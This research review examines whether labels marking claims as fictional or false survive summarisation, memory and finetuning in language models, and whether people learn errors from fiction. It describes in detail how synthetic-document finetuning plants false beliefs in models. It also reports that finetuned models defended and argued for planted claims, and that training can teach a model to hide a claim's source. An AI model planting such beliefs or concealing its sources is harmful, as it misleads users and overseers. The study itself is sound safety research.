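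The form of the label affects whether it survives when a model shortens the text. *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) tested 60 uncertain claims, each written once with the uncertainty in brackets and once with it in labelled fields such as "CERTAINTY: rumor". A model then shortened the notes under tight word limits. Claude Haiku 4.5 preserved the uncertainty in 30.3% of the labelled notes and 14.4% of the bracketed ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 preserved it in 56.1% of the labelled notes and 40.8% of the bracketed ones. Making the bracketed text longer did not help. A field that says "STATUS: fiction" might work as well, but Kwon did not test one.

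Even when a note keeps its qualifying words, a model may ignore them. In the tests with Alice, Kwon gave different versions of the note directly to five models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly approved 81% of requests both when the note stated that Alice was an administrator and when it attributed that claim to a user. It approved none when the note said that she was "probably" an administrator. The attribution made almost no difference to four of the five models. A note saying "the user states that the Venetian republic lasted until 1870" might therefore do little to stop a model from treating the date as fact. "In the user's novel" should work better because it marks the claim as invented rather than just second-hand, but this is a guess.

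The models had nothing to check Alice's status against. When Kwon gave three of them a reliable staff directory, they made no wrong approvals. For famous events, a model's stored knowledge can serve the same purpose. If the novelist makes up a minor treaty or changes the birthplace of an obscure composer, the model has much less knowledge to check against. These are also the details she is least likely to check a year later, when she no longer remembers which ones she invented.

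### Evidence from later sessions

Pulipaka and colleagues measured how often memories affect answers when they shouldn't. They gave 18 models between 4 and 16 notes about an imaginary user, followed by a question. In 200 items, the notes were about one part of the user's life and were irrelevant to a question about another. In 200 more, the notes recorded beliefs or traits that should not have affected an objective answer. The median failure rate was 53% on the first set and almost 98% on the second. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate on both, at 4% and 59%.

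These figures don't measure how often ordinary users run into the problem, because the researchers used an automated search to find items that made models fail and counted an item as failed if even one of three answers was bad. Failures on the first set were 2 to 12 times less common when the researchers swapped in notes from other items, so the content of the notes mattered, not just the presence of a memory. Adding several turns of unrelated conversation before the question made little difference.

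The first set comes closer to measuring a leak, while the second mostly measures agreement with the user. If agreement is as common as the second set suggests, it could make a leak hard to detect in any experiment that stores the premise as the user's own belief. However, the notes describe users' lives and opinions, not the plots of their novels.

Other benchmarks have the same gap. According to *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), *OP-Bench* (2026) tests irrelevant personalisation, repetition and excessive agreement. Its "fictional memories" are plausible made-up details about a user, and its instructions rule out anything absurd or fantastical. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) creates false memories by changing one detail of a true memory, and does not mark them as invented.

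The documented cases that resemble a leak involve preferences and pictures. The reporter of Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) once asked for a vegetarian meal plan without lentils, and ChatGPT saved a dislike of lentils as a lasting fact about the reporter. The blog earthli describes a case from Willison in which ChatGPT added a giant sign to a picture, and the sign's text came from an earlier chat. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) mentions cases from a large commercial assistant in which irrelevant memories interfered with what users wanted.

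There is little direct evidence that fictional premises carry over between sessions. Memory systems can store a claim without recording whether it was presented as fact or fiction, and stored notes can distort later answers, but no published study appears to trace a fictional premise from a story to a false factual answer in another session.

Retrieving fewer memories would reduce the risk, but the model would also miss helpful ones. When Pulipaka and colleagues required memories to be much closer in meaning to the question, the average failure rate on the irrelevant-memory items fell from 50% to 0%, but the rate of failing to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. Such a filter may not help the novelist anyway, because her note about Venice is close in meaning both to a question about her next chapter and to one about the museum leaflet. The system should retrieve the note for the chapter.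 If it also does so for the leaflet, the words "in the user's novel" are the model's only indication that it should not use the date.

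## What models learn from training documents labelled fictional or false

The words "in the user's novel" can guide a model only while they are in its context. A training document is no longer in context when the model answers a question. If a warning at the top of the document said that everything below it was invented, the weights have to encode both the content and the fact that it is invented. Otherwise, the model may present the content as fact in conversations where nobody has mentioned a story.

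The effect of these labels matters because researchers increasingly train models on text written for training. For example, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on synthetic documents about the specification for how the model should behave. Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, points out that such collections often have to include false claims, or examples of bad behaviour, that a model should recognise without adopting, so labelling them seems the obvious precaution.

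### How researchers train a claim into a model

Most of the evidence comes from synthetic document finetuning. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used this five-step procedure to plant 24 false claims, normally one at a time, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

1. The researchers start from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. It includes background, supporting reasons and consequences. If gravity followed a different law, for instance, the description could settle whether a year would still be as long.
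2. A language model proposes types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, then ideas for particular documents, and then writes them.
3. The language model criticises and revises each document.
4. The researchers put the same short tag in front of every document and mix 40,000 of them with 40,000 ordinary web pages.
5. They finetune the target model to predict this text word by word, leaving out the tag.

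The documents average about 500 tokens (words or word fragments), and each claim takes about 20 million tokens. Belief in a claim usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. It depended much more on whether the documents were consistent with each other and directly supported the claim than on whether they looked real.

Some claims were much harder to plant than others. Slocum and colleagues sorted them into four groups.

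| Group | Example of a false claim | What the model already knows |
|---|---|---|
| After the training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025. | Nothing that contradicts it |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022. | Reports of what really happened |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. | Technical knowledge that conflicts with it on inspection |
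| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law. | Basic science or history |

### Testing how deep a belief goes

A model that repeats "450°F" may have learned only a phrase. Slocum and colleagues therefore measured what they call belief depth in three ways.

The first is generality, or whether the model uses the claim when nobody asks about it. The cake model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. The second is robustness. The model was told that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. It also had to find the errors in a text that contained the claim, and another model argued against the claim for four turns. The third is internal similarity, or whether the model's activations for the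 planted claim resemble its activations for true statements.

For comparison, the researchers put the same claims in a prompt. Claude wrote 20 prompts, making them as convincing as it could, and the researchers kept the most effective one for each claim. Prompting did about as well as training on generality for most claims. When challenged, however, prompted models often abandoned the claim, while finetuned models mostly defended it. Some finetuned models tried to persuade their opponent, citing details from the invented world.

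More reasoning didn't help either. Slocum and colleagues planted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens while questioning its own knowledge. It changed its position while reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer. In one answer it acknowledged that 350°F was common advice for cakes but still chose 450°F.

Egregiously false claims were the exception. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it.

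The internal measurements are harder to interpret. An ordinary truth probe classified most planted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, whether the claim came from training or from a prompt. So the probe couldn't distinguish a claim the model would defend from one it would soon give up. A stricter test used a smaller Llama model with 20 false and 20 true claims planted together. The researchers trained a classifier to separate true from false statements on all topics but one, then tested it on that one. The classifier identified most of the planted false claims as false, but missed all of those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. Slocum and colleagues warn that the model may still believe the claims identified as false, because the classifier seemed to respond partly to how often the synthetic documents described things as surprising.

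The paper treats the prompted models' behaviour as a weakness because its aim was to create lasting beliefs, but the behaviour is mostly a strength for keeping a premise separate from factual claims. In a related experiment, the original model was told to pretend that a false claim was true. It went along with the claim on direct questions but gave it up when told to scrutinise its reasoning, much as a person would after supposing something for the sake of argument. The finetuned models received nearly the same signal to return to reality but mostly continued to treat the false claims as true.

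But those models were trained on documents that presented the claim as fact, so they had not mistaken a fictional or counterfactual premise for a factual claim. The documents must be labelled fictional or false to test whether models keep the two apart.

### Adding a disclaimer

Slocum and colleagues added labels to test whether future models might see through synthetic documents. In one version, every document opened with a sentence saying that the document was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. A longer version also summarised the claim and identified which parts were false. Another described each text as a "fake document from Makebelievistan". The table shows the effects of these disclaimers and of an instruction to pretend.

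| Training text | Label | Effect on belief |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Short or long disclaimer | Weaker, but only for egregious claims |
| Chats between a user and an assistant | Disclaimer in the user's or the assistant's message | Weaker, but only for egregious claims |
| Documents | Summary of the false claims and an instruction to pretend they are true | None for egregious claims, and weaker for others on one of the tests |
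| Chats | The same kind of instruction, placed in the system prompt | None for any group |

The model could understand the disclaimers. When the researchers showed it the documents and asked whether they were trustworthy, it cited the disclaimer and identified the content as false. Even without a disclaimer, the original Llama model rated the documents on many topics as highly artificial, but still learned their claims.

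The scoring may hide part of the disclaimers' effect. A second model judged whether each answer fitted the false world or the real one, and the researchers discarded ambiguous answers. If a disclaimer made the trained model hedge, for example by mentioning both temperatures, the researchers would have discarded some of those answers, leaving the belief rate unchanged.

The instruction to pretend worked much better, but only in chats. Slocum and colleagues suggest that it puts the model into a role, and that the model then learns what the training teaches as part of that role, without changing what it asserts in its normal voice. This remains a hypothesis about what happens inside the model, because the experiment measured only its answers. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that in the chats the model practised making false statements when a system prompt told it to, and was then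 tested without that prompt. Documents give it no such practice, because nobody in them is following an instruction.

The system prompt also contained the false claims. Training stores a claim less strongly in a model's weights when the model can copy it from its context, which might be why the model did not retain the claims. This can't be the whole explanation, because the longer disclaimer also summarised the claims and had little effect.

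Anthropic, which develops Claude, describes a behavioural parallel called inoculation prompting. Instructing models to misbehave during training made them behave better when tested. In both cases, the instruction gives the model a reason for the output that no longer applies once the instruction is removed.

### Labels before and after every document

Penman reports that a later team established that models' tendency to learn claims labelled as false is a robust effect, and named it *Negation Neglect*. In one of the team's main examples, documents claimed that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. According to Penman, models came to believe this from about 10,000 documents, despite strongly worded statements before and after each one that none of it had happened. He adds that models trained on examples of misbehaviour labelled as forbidden adopted the misbehaviour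 nearly as often as models trained on the same examples without the label.

Penman ran his own comparison on Qwen3-8B with four test sets. The Sheeran set and a set about an invented Portland dentist each had about 10,000 documents, which he mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. The other two sets covered 24 invented novelists and 50 invented entities from different fields. For each novelist or entity, he finetuned a fresh copy of the model for only 20 steps on a handful of short texts. The table gives the share of answers that treated the planted claim as fictional or false.

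| Training method | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Mixed entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents without labels | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Documents with labels before and after | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Goggles, no labels | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Goggles naming a source, no labels | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| In-context distillation | 0.95 | 1.00 | not tested | not tested |

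The first two rows matter most to anyone who plans to rely on labels. On three of the four sets, the labels made almost no difference. On the dentist set, the model rejected the claim less often with labels than without, but the 0.30 has a margin of 0.20 either way, so it would be rash to conclude that labels backfire.

The Sheeran result may be consistent with what Slocum and colleagues found. Their disclaimers weakened belief in egregious claims, and a singer winning an Olympic sprint is hardly plausible, but the claim contradicts a sports result rather than a law of physics. It may therefore belong with their false accounts of recent events, where disclaimers did little. Penman's model was also much smaller.

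His scores also have weaknesses. GPT-5.5 graded the answers on the first two sets against a rubric written for each question, but Qwen3-8B itself graded the other two. An answer that failed to reject the claim might just have been incoherent, so a score of 0.22 doesn't mean the model believed the claim in exactly 78% of its answers.

### Changing the training step instead of the text

Penman's method, Goggles, leaves the documents unlabelled and changes what the model learns from them. In ordinary finetuning, the computer calculates a *gradient* at each step, which gives the direction in which to change every weight so that the training text becomes more likely. Penman used a common shortcut called LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. If a layer of the model turns an input x into Wx, the addition turns it into

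Wx + BAx,

where W stays fixed and training changes only the much smaller matrices A and B.

A Goggles module is a set of small networks, one for each of these LoRA additions. For each token, each network takes in the layer's input, the gradient arriving at the layer's output, and the addition's current contribution. It then calculates a correction r to the ordinary gradient g, and finetuning updates A and B using g + r. After finetuning, the user removes the module and keeps ordinary LoRA additions whose weights were trained with the corrected gradients.

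The module has to learn which corrections make a model treat content as fictional, so Penman trained it on many rounds of practice finetuning. In each round, a "student" copy of Qwen3-8B trains on documents through the module and then gets questions without any mention of fiction. A "teacher", which is the same model without finetuning, supplies the target answers. For questions about the planted claims, its prompt contains the claim, the corresponding real fact and a statement that the document is fictional. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, has two parts:

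loss = KL(claim questions) + λ · KL(unrelated questions).

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's next-token probabilities are from the teacher's. Suppose the teacher gives "fictional" a probability of 0.9 and "real" 0.1, and the student gives the reverse. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9), or about 1.76. If the two agreed, it would be 0. Penman set λ to 1, which gives both parts equal weight.

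The first part trains the student to answer questions about the claim as the teacher does, for example by describing an invented polymer and adding that it does not exist. The second part compares the student with the original model on ordinary quiz questions and requests. Without this comparison, a module that made the student call everything fictional could score well.

Averaged over the four sets, the model rejected the claim in 9% of answers with labels and 88% with Goggles (the paper's abstract gives 91%). The model's scores on two general benchmarks stayed within the margin of error of the original's. Its knowledge of real facts surrounding the invented subjects changed about as little as it did after ordinary finetuning.

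A second module taught the student more specifically that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had planted the content to test models. The student mentioned Redwood in 79% of the answers that rejected a claim about the dentist but in only 10% of those about Sheeran, and never on neutral questions. Roughly as a person would, it mostly mentioned the source when a question was about whether something was real, and otherwise just corrected the false claim.

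*In-context distillation* is simpler because it needs no module. The student trains on the planted documents and the teacher's answers to questions about them at the same time. The loss is the ordinary finetuning loss plus β times the divergence from the teacher. Penman tried β values of 0.5, 1 and 2, which worked about equally well. The method did at least as well as the basic version of Goggles on the two sets where he ran it. However, every new subject needs its own questions and teacher answers. Penman did not test the method on the other two sets, which he estimates would have required about 1,000 questions.

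For a developer with a single collection of fictional documents, in-context distillation looks like the better choice. A Goggles module took about 190 hours of computing on high-end graphics chips to train, and each new frame or model needs its own module. Goggles makes more sense when new documents keep arriving. Both methods require someone to know which documents are fictional. Penman has tested Goggles only on LoRA additions to one model with 8 billion parameters. He also reports that the frame doesn't work when finetuning uses a lower learning rate (smaller changes at each step) than those used in the module's training. Yet his Sheeran and dentist runs worked at a rate ten times lower than the 20-step runs, perhaps because they lasted 656 steps, so it isn't clear how low the rate can be.

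### Tying a claim to a tag

Sutradhar and Roger worked on almost the reverse problem, trying to make Qwen3-8B believe any claim, even a false one, that they put in a tagged line of the prompt. They finetuned the model once on synthetic documents about many different claims, with each document preceded by its own claim in the tag. They then tested the model on claims it had not been trained on.

Finetuning on more claims made the model more likely to assert a new claim without citing the prompt. On simple questions, the share of answers that did this rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after 100 training claims and 86% after 10,000. After a user objected twice, the original model still asserted a false claim in 0.6% of conversations, and a finetuned model did so in 47%. Further training that rewarded the finetuned model for not mentioning its source raised its rate to 55%.

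Finetuning also changed the model's activations. Sutradhar and Roger used a tool that translates activations partway through the model into words, and counted how many of the top ten were words such as "false" or "mistaken". Just after the tag, the original model averaged 0.53 such words for false claims and 0.01 for true ones, while the finetuned model averaged 0.01 for both. The count also fell for false statements elsewhere in the system prompt, from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34, which suggests that the training made the model generally less likely to treat statements in its instructions as false.

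A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, behaved differently. After training on 1,000 or more claims, it acted on about 90% of new ones but asserted at most 20% without naming the prompt as their source, so it mostly kept track of where they had come from. Sutradhar and Roger caution that penalising any mention of the source can teach a model to hide it without changing what it believes.

One set of experiments tried to train a model to believe a claim only when its tag was present. After training on tagged documents alone, the model asserted the claims without the tag 56% of the time at the lowest learning rate and 77% at the highest. The next experiments added ordinary requests with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant claim in the tag, each paired with the original model's answer. With these examples and the lowest learning rate, belief without the tag stayed at the original model's level. So a tag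 at the start of a document can limit where a claim applies, as long as the training data also shows what to do when the tag is missing.

### Why the label gets lost

Penman tentatively suggests that labels fail because they are much shorter than the documents they label. Finetuning adjusts the weights to predict every token, but a one-sentence disclaimer in front of 500 tokens makes up only a few per cent of the text, and the rest supports the claim.

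Length probably plays some part, but the disclaimer experiments suggest it isn't the main cause. Slocum and colleagues' longer disclaimer worked no better than the short one, except on egregious claims. Both were much shorter than the document, however, so nobody has tested a label as long as its document.

What the training rewards may matter more. A report of Sheeran's victory continues much the same whether or not a warning comes first. The model gets better at predicting the report by learning the details of the victory, and gains almost nothing from connecting them to the warning, because no later text depends on that connection. In-context distillation adds text that does depend on it, namely questions whose correct answer is that the event never happened. The contrasting examples used by Sutradhar and Roger do something similar, as does the toy world of Yamin and colleagues, where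 a symbol marks the counterfactual questions but not the ordinary facts. This explanation fits all three results, though none of the experiments was designed to test it.

Penman also reports that, in Negation Neglect, one setting of the weights makes the model treat claims in line with their labels, but this setting is unstable, and continued finetuning moves the model away from it. We would expect this if the training objective hardly distinguished between a model that has learned the warning and one that hasn't.

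Another possible cause is the narrowness of the data, since finetuning on thousands of documents about one subject has its own side effects. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on a false account of how Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, won approval. Without the tag and the ordinary web pages, such training could make a model mention the drug when someone asked about careers in healthcare policy. Models also named the subject they had been trained on about as often when asked what *true* information they had recently learned as when asked what *false* information they had learned, so they were responding to the subject's prominence rather than its truth.

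The tag and the web pages greatly reduced these stray mentions but had little effect on belief. Narrow data therefore explains why a claim appears in unrelated conversations better than it explains why the model believes it. Penman's longer runs also included ordinary text, and the labels failed there too. But the data was still narrow in that every document on the subject supported the claim, and none discussed it from outside as an invention.

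Models can pick up some signals about which text to trust. Penman cites 2024 work by Krasheninnikov and colleagues as showing that models implicitly learn to weight information by how reliable its source appears. Slocum and colleagues cite the same work but found little sign of this in their experiments. They rewrote their documents to name well-known institutions, believable invented ones or none, and the models' belief in the documents' claims hardly changed. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief on some tests, but the rewording also changed the documents in other ways.

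The two findings are compatible if a model has to learn which sources to trust from how often other training text contradicts them. In a set of documents that all agree, a famous university, an invented institute and a document that describes itself as fake would appear equally reliable to the model.

### Why models still know that Hogwarts is fictional

Language models have trained on a great deal of fiction, but they don't think that Hogwarts is a real school. In Sutradhar and Roger's test with real and fictional entities, Qwen3-8B gave 24 well-known fictional names, including Hogwarts and Darth Vader, an average probability of only 0.2% of being real.

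Harry Potter differs from the labelled documents in three ways. A huge number of reviews, author interviews and articles about the films treat Hogwarts as an invention. They work like the contrasting examples, because a model can't predict them well without learning that the school is fictional. The stories also contradict basic knowledge about the world, and disclaimers did help when claims were egregious. Finally, the novels read as fiction, whereas researchers wrote most of the synthetic documents to resemble factual text such as news reports and textbooks.

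Like Penman's results, the objection shows that models can store the fact that something is fictional, but not that they learn this from a label on the text itself.

Results for well-known fictional names may also not apply to unfamiliar ones. Sutradhar and Roger repeated their measurement on 25 copies of the model, each finetuned on unlabelled documents about a single false claim. The average probability of "real" rose only to 6.3% for the famous names, but it rose from 0.8% to 34.3% for invented names that were new to the model, such as the Ondari River. The copies gave real things as high a probability of "real" as before, so the finetuning had mainly made them more likely to accept unfamiliar names. The model that treated tagged claims as true showed a smaller rise, to 11.6%.

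The risk is probably greatest for plausible details in fiction that few people discuss. For example, there may be no review or encyclopedia article that identifies a minor treaty in a little-known novel as invented. None of these experiments trained a model on actual novels, with or without the kind of label that psychologists have tested on human readers, so it is unknown how often models learn such details as facts. A direct test would finetune one copy of a model on an obscure novel alone and another on the same novel with a few reviews, then ask both about details the author made up.

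## What people come to believe from fiction

Psychologists have run tests of this kind on people since the 1980s. They put a few false statements about the real world into a story, ask readers factual questions afterwards, and compare their answers with those of people who read the story without the false statements.

The experiments test errors in characters' passing remarks about an ocean, a capital city or dental health, which readers would normally expect a realistic story to get right, rather than obvious inventions like Hogwarts, which few adults believe in after finishing a Harry Potter novel. A passing remark is a less definite premise than "Paris is in Italy". If a character calls the Atlantic the largest ocean in the world, readers can't tell whether the character is wrong, the author is wrong, or oceans have different sizes in the story. But the question readers are asked later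 is about the real world, so a reader who answers "the Atlantic" has carried the story's error into a factual claim.

### The largest ocean in the world

Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning Facts From Fiction*, had people read short stories and then take a general-knowledge test. *Facts from Fiction* (Houts, 2021), a master's thesis that adapts the same stories, explains that each fact came in three versions. For example, in the misleading version of one fact, the narrator has sailed across the Atlantic, "the largest ocean in the world". The accurate version names the Pacific, and the neutral version says only that the narrator has crossed the largest ocean in the world. After reading, participants worked on an unrelated visual task and then answered the general-knowledge questions in their own words.

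The neutral version serves as the baseline, like the fresh conversation in a leak test. People who had read the misleading version gave the story's answer more often, and the correct answer less often, than people who had read the neutral one. This happened with better-known facts as well as obscure ones, and reading the stories repeatedly made the effect stronger. The accurate versions made correct answers more common. In a follow-up, also called *Learning facts from fiction*, Marsh, Balota and Roediger (2005) found that stories containing relatively well-known facts improved the answers of younger adults, older adults and people with early Alzheimer's disease. A reader who ignored everything in fiction would avoid the errors but also lose this benefit.

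Errors in stories can mislead people even about facts they already know. In *Creating illusions of knowledge*, Fazio, Barber and colleagues (2013) gave participants a general-knowledge test. Two weeks later, according to a description of the procedure in *More than true or false*, the participants read stories with plausible errors about some of the same facts and then answered the questions again. They repeated errors from the stories even on questions that they had first answered correctly with the highest level of confidence. The effect was as large for facts they had known as for facts they hadn't.

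Eslick, Fazio and Marsh (2011), in *Ironic Effects of Drawing Attention to Story Errors*, also found that readers picked up errors about well-known facts (such as the capital of Russia), but less often than errors about obscure ones (such as the capital of Kentucky). This is hard to reconcile with the finding that prior knowledge offered no protection. Perhaps a fact that nearly everyone knows and often hears is more secure than one a particular participant happened to get right two weeks earlier, even confidently.

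Participants in the 2003 experiments knew they were using the stories to answer questions. But reading the stories also made them more likely to believe they had known the answers before the experiment, including wrong answers that people rarely gave without reading the stories. This may be the paper's most troubling result, because people who think they have always known that the Atlantic is the largest ocean have no reason to look it up.

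### Warning the audience

In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), Marsh and Fazio tried three ways of making readers more careful. First they warned some readers that the stories might contain errors, which made no difference. Next they warned everyone and wrote the stories at either a sixth-grade or a twelfth-grade reading level, reasoning that easier text would leave readers more attention for spotting mistakes, but this didn't help either. In the third experiment, readers had to look for errors after every sentence. They then repeated fewer of the stories' errors on the later test, but still repeated some.

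Dreyer (2013), summarizing the work for the blog OnFiction, adds that readers repeated 5% of the errors they had noticed while reading. This low figure suggests that most of the repeated errors were ones readers never noticed. Giving readers more time isn't a substitute for checking each sentence, since readers reproduced more errors when experimenters slowed the stories down. Eslick and colleagues also found that drawing attention to the statements that needed checking could make readers more likely to repeat the errors.

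In *Using Popular Films to Enhance Classroom Learning* (2009), Butler, Zaromb and colleagues tested warnings about errors in historical films. Students studied accurate texts about historical topics and watched film clips that agreed with the texts on some points and contradicted them on others. Before each clip, they received a general warning, a specific warning that identified exactly what was wrong, or no warning. A week later, they took a test on the texts.

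The clips improved students' memory of the text where the two agreed. When a clip contradicted the text, some students gave the film's version and, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, misattributed it to the text. This mistake is clearer than calling the Atlantic the largest ocean, because the question was about what a particular text contained.

The general warning didn't prevent the problem. The specific warning worked much better, but accounts differ on how much. In WashU's *Historical movies help students learn*, a university news release, Butler says that it "completely negated" the effect. Education Week (2009) reports more cautiously that fewer students retained the misinformation. It also reports only 54 participants, too few to tell whether the warning eliminated the effect or just greatly reduced it.

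In a specific warning, as Education Week describes it, the teacher tells students what the film shows and what really happened. Students therefore learn the right answer before they see the wrong one, while with a general warning they have to find the error themselves. The specific warning may have worked by teaching them one fact, without making them more cautious about films. If so, it would not protect them against errors the teacher missed.

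History teachers ask students to find the errors in popular films as an exercise in critical thinking. Umanath, Butler and Marsh (2012) tested this exercise with films that each contradicted the text on one point. Telling participants to watch for inaccuracies did not reduce the amount of misinformation they picked up.

In research on corrections of supposedly factual reports, a "specific" warning means something different. In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010), people read information that was later retracted. The specific warning explained in detail that retracted information tends to keep influencing people's reasoning, but didn't say which information was false. It reduced the influence without ending it, and a reminder that facts are not always properly checked reduced it less. So explaining the effect may help somewhat even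 when the warning doesn't identify the false information, although the participants weren't reading fiction.

### Stored with other knowledge or apart from it

A reader might store what she learns from a story separately from the rest of her knowledge, or combine the two. If the separation were complete, the story couldn't affect her answers on a general-knowledge test. If there were none, she would treat the story's claims like anything else she had learned. The separation could also be partial. For example, she might recall the information easily while thinking about the story and less easily at other times.

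Potts and colleagues studied this question in the 1980s, including in a 1989 paper on how people add new information to their knowledge of the world. Gerrig and Prentice followed in 1991 with *The Representation of Fictional Information*. *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* (Appel and Richter, 2007) describes the first experiment. Participants read a story, "The Kidnapping", in which a radical group seems to take a student prisoner, but his parents and friends turn out to have staged it with the help of an actor. The characters also exchange claims about the real world, half of them false, such as that toothbrushing is bad for the gums or that most mental illness is contagious.

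Participants then judged whether such claims were true in the real world. They took longer if the story had contained the false version, and Gerrig and Prentice concluded that fictional information had entered into the participants' judgements. However, a slow answer can still be correct. Someone who hesitates before agreeing that toothbrushing is healthy has had to deal with a competing claim, but may have rejected it easily.

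In their second experiment, Gerrig and Prentice found signs that readers still kept the story's information partly separate. They therefore proposed *hybrid representations*, in which information from fiction is linked to both its story and the reader's knowledge of the world. This helps explain how participants in Marsh and colleagues' experiments could use a story's answer on a factual test and still know, at least at first, that it came from the story.

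### From quiz answers to beliefs

A quiz answer may only be the first thing that comes to mind. Later experiments asked how strongly people agreed with a story's claims. In 1997 Prentice, Gerrig and Bailis gave students stories that contained weak, unsupported claims and were set either at the students' own university or at another one. Only the stories set at the other university persuaded them. A familiar setting seemed to prompt readers to examine the claims more carefully.

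Wheeler, Green and Brock reported three exact replications in 1999. Students again became more willing to accept the claims, including blatantly false ones, but the setting made no reliable difference. That result removes most of the support for the idea that readers are more skeptical when a story is set somewhere they know. Appel and Richter report in their review that stories in later experiments persuaded both people who tend to think carefully about what they read and people who don't.

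Appel and Richter investigated how long the effect lasts. General theories of persuasion predicted that it would fade, because under those theories a message changes people's minds for long only if they think it through, and readers of a novel seldom stop to evaluate a remark about toothbrushing. Theories of fiction predicted that it would grow. According to them, *transportation*, the experience of being lost in a story, leaves vivid memories of the story's content but little record of where each claim came from. A reader may at first discount a claim because it comes from fiction, then forget its source and become more persuaded over time. Psychologists call such an increase a *sleeper effect*.

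Appel and Richter had 81 people read either a story with true and false claims about the world or a control story, and measured their beliefs immediately or two weeks later. The false claims had a large effect on readers' beliefs immediately, and a larger one in the group tested after two weeks. Readers' certainty about their beliefs fell immediately after the story but was back to normal after two weeks. Appel and Richter take this as evidence that the readers had integrated the claims into their knowledge of the world.

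The certainty results have another possible explanation. People who read that toothbrushing is harmful might feel less sure of their opinion for a while, then regain their certainty because they forget that anything unsettled them. Their certainty could therefore return even if the claim never became part of their general knowledge. But this wouldn't explain why agreement with the false claims grew. The groups were also small. If the researchers divided the 81 people about evenly between two stories and two delays, each group had around 20, which is not many for showing that one effect is larger than another.

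Fiction doesn't always persuade. *These Are Just Stories, Mulder* (2018) found that exposure to conspiracist fiction did not make people's own beliefs more conspiracist. The researchers suggest that low perceived realism may partly explain this. Believing in a vast conspiracy is also a much bigger change than getting a fact about an ocean wrong. A 2013 meta-analysis by Tukachinsky and Tokunaga found a correlation of 0.32 between transportation (absorption in a story) and changes in beliefs and attitudes, which means that differences in transportation account for about a tenth of the variation in those changes (0.32 squared). The correlation doesn't show that absorption causes people to believe a story, because they might become more absorbed in stories they already find believable.

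Marsh and colleagues' basic finding has held up better. Houts again found that misleading stories lowered readers' accuracy on the test, and that plausible errors led them to give the same wrong answers.

### Why a passing remark gets through

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert proposed in 1991 that people can't understand a statement without initially accepting it. In his account, rejecting it is a second step that takes effort, and a distracted or absorbed reader may never take that step. Gerrig and Rapp (2004), in *Psychological Processes Underlying Literary Impact*, interpret their experiments as showing that readers must make a deliberate effort to reject what they learn from literary stories. They call this a "willing construction of disbelief", reversing the usual phrase "willing suspension of disbelief", which implies that disbelief comes first.

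A second explanation is that readers forget the source. Appel and Richter cite evidence from Marsh and colleagues that people can usually tell which information came from a story shortly after reading it, but are less accurate after a week. Psychologists call working out where a memory came from *source monitoring*. *Memory of fictional information* (2023), a theoretical review, argues that source monitoring by itself can't account for how people separate fact from fiction. A reader who remembers learning about Napoleon's invasion of Russia from *War and Peace* still can't tell from that memory whether the invasion happened.

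Trusting a story's background facts may also be reasonable. Writers of realistic fiction usually get basic geography right, so a reader who accepts such details without checking will learn more truths than errors. This is close to David Lewis's point that people can learn from a novel when author and reader share an understanding about its background. The experimenters break that understanding by putting more deliberate errors in their stories than most published novels contain.

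If readers are exercising this kind of trust, they should be less inclined to believe untrustworthy stories and sources, and often they are. Houts cites experiments by Rapp and colleagues in which readers picked up errors more readily from realistic stories than from ones with dragons or witches, and by Hinze and colleagues in which plausible errors had much more effect than implausible ones. In Houts's own materials, a story might say the largest planet is Saturn (plausible) or Pluto (implausible). Henkel and Mattson found that people were more willing to believe little-known claims from a book or website labelled reliable.

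Houts also tried giving readers a reason to distrust the narrator. Some stories made two absurd statements, for example that the Pilgrims sailed on the *Titanic*, before the statement being tested. If trust alone explained what readers picked up, the absurd statements should have made them less likely to pick up a plausible error that came next, but there was no clear effect. When the next statement was true, however, these readers did clearly worse on the test than people who had read accurate statements first.

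The table compares the explanations by whether each would lead us to expect the main findings.

| Finding | Acceptance comes first | Readers forget the source | Trust in authors is reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors appear on a test soon after reading, while readers can still name the source | Yes | No | Yes |
| Persuasion is greater after two weeks | Not by itself | Yes | Not by itself |
| Plausible errors spread more than absurd ones | Only if absurdity triggers the effort to reject | No | Yes |
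| Errors replace answers that readers gave confidently before | Yes | Not by itself | No |
| Checking every sentence reduces errors | Yes | Not by itself | Yes, since checking can reveal that trust is misplaced |

No single explanation in the table accounts for every row, but more than one can be true at once. A reader could accept a remark in a novel because authors are usually right about such things, and later believe it more firmly because she has forgotten that it came from fiction.

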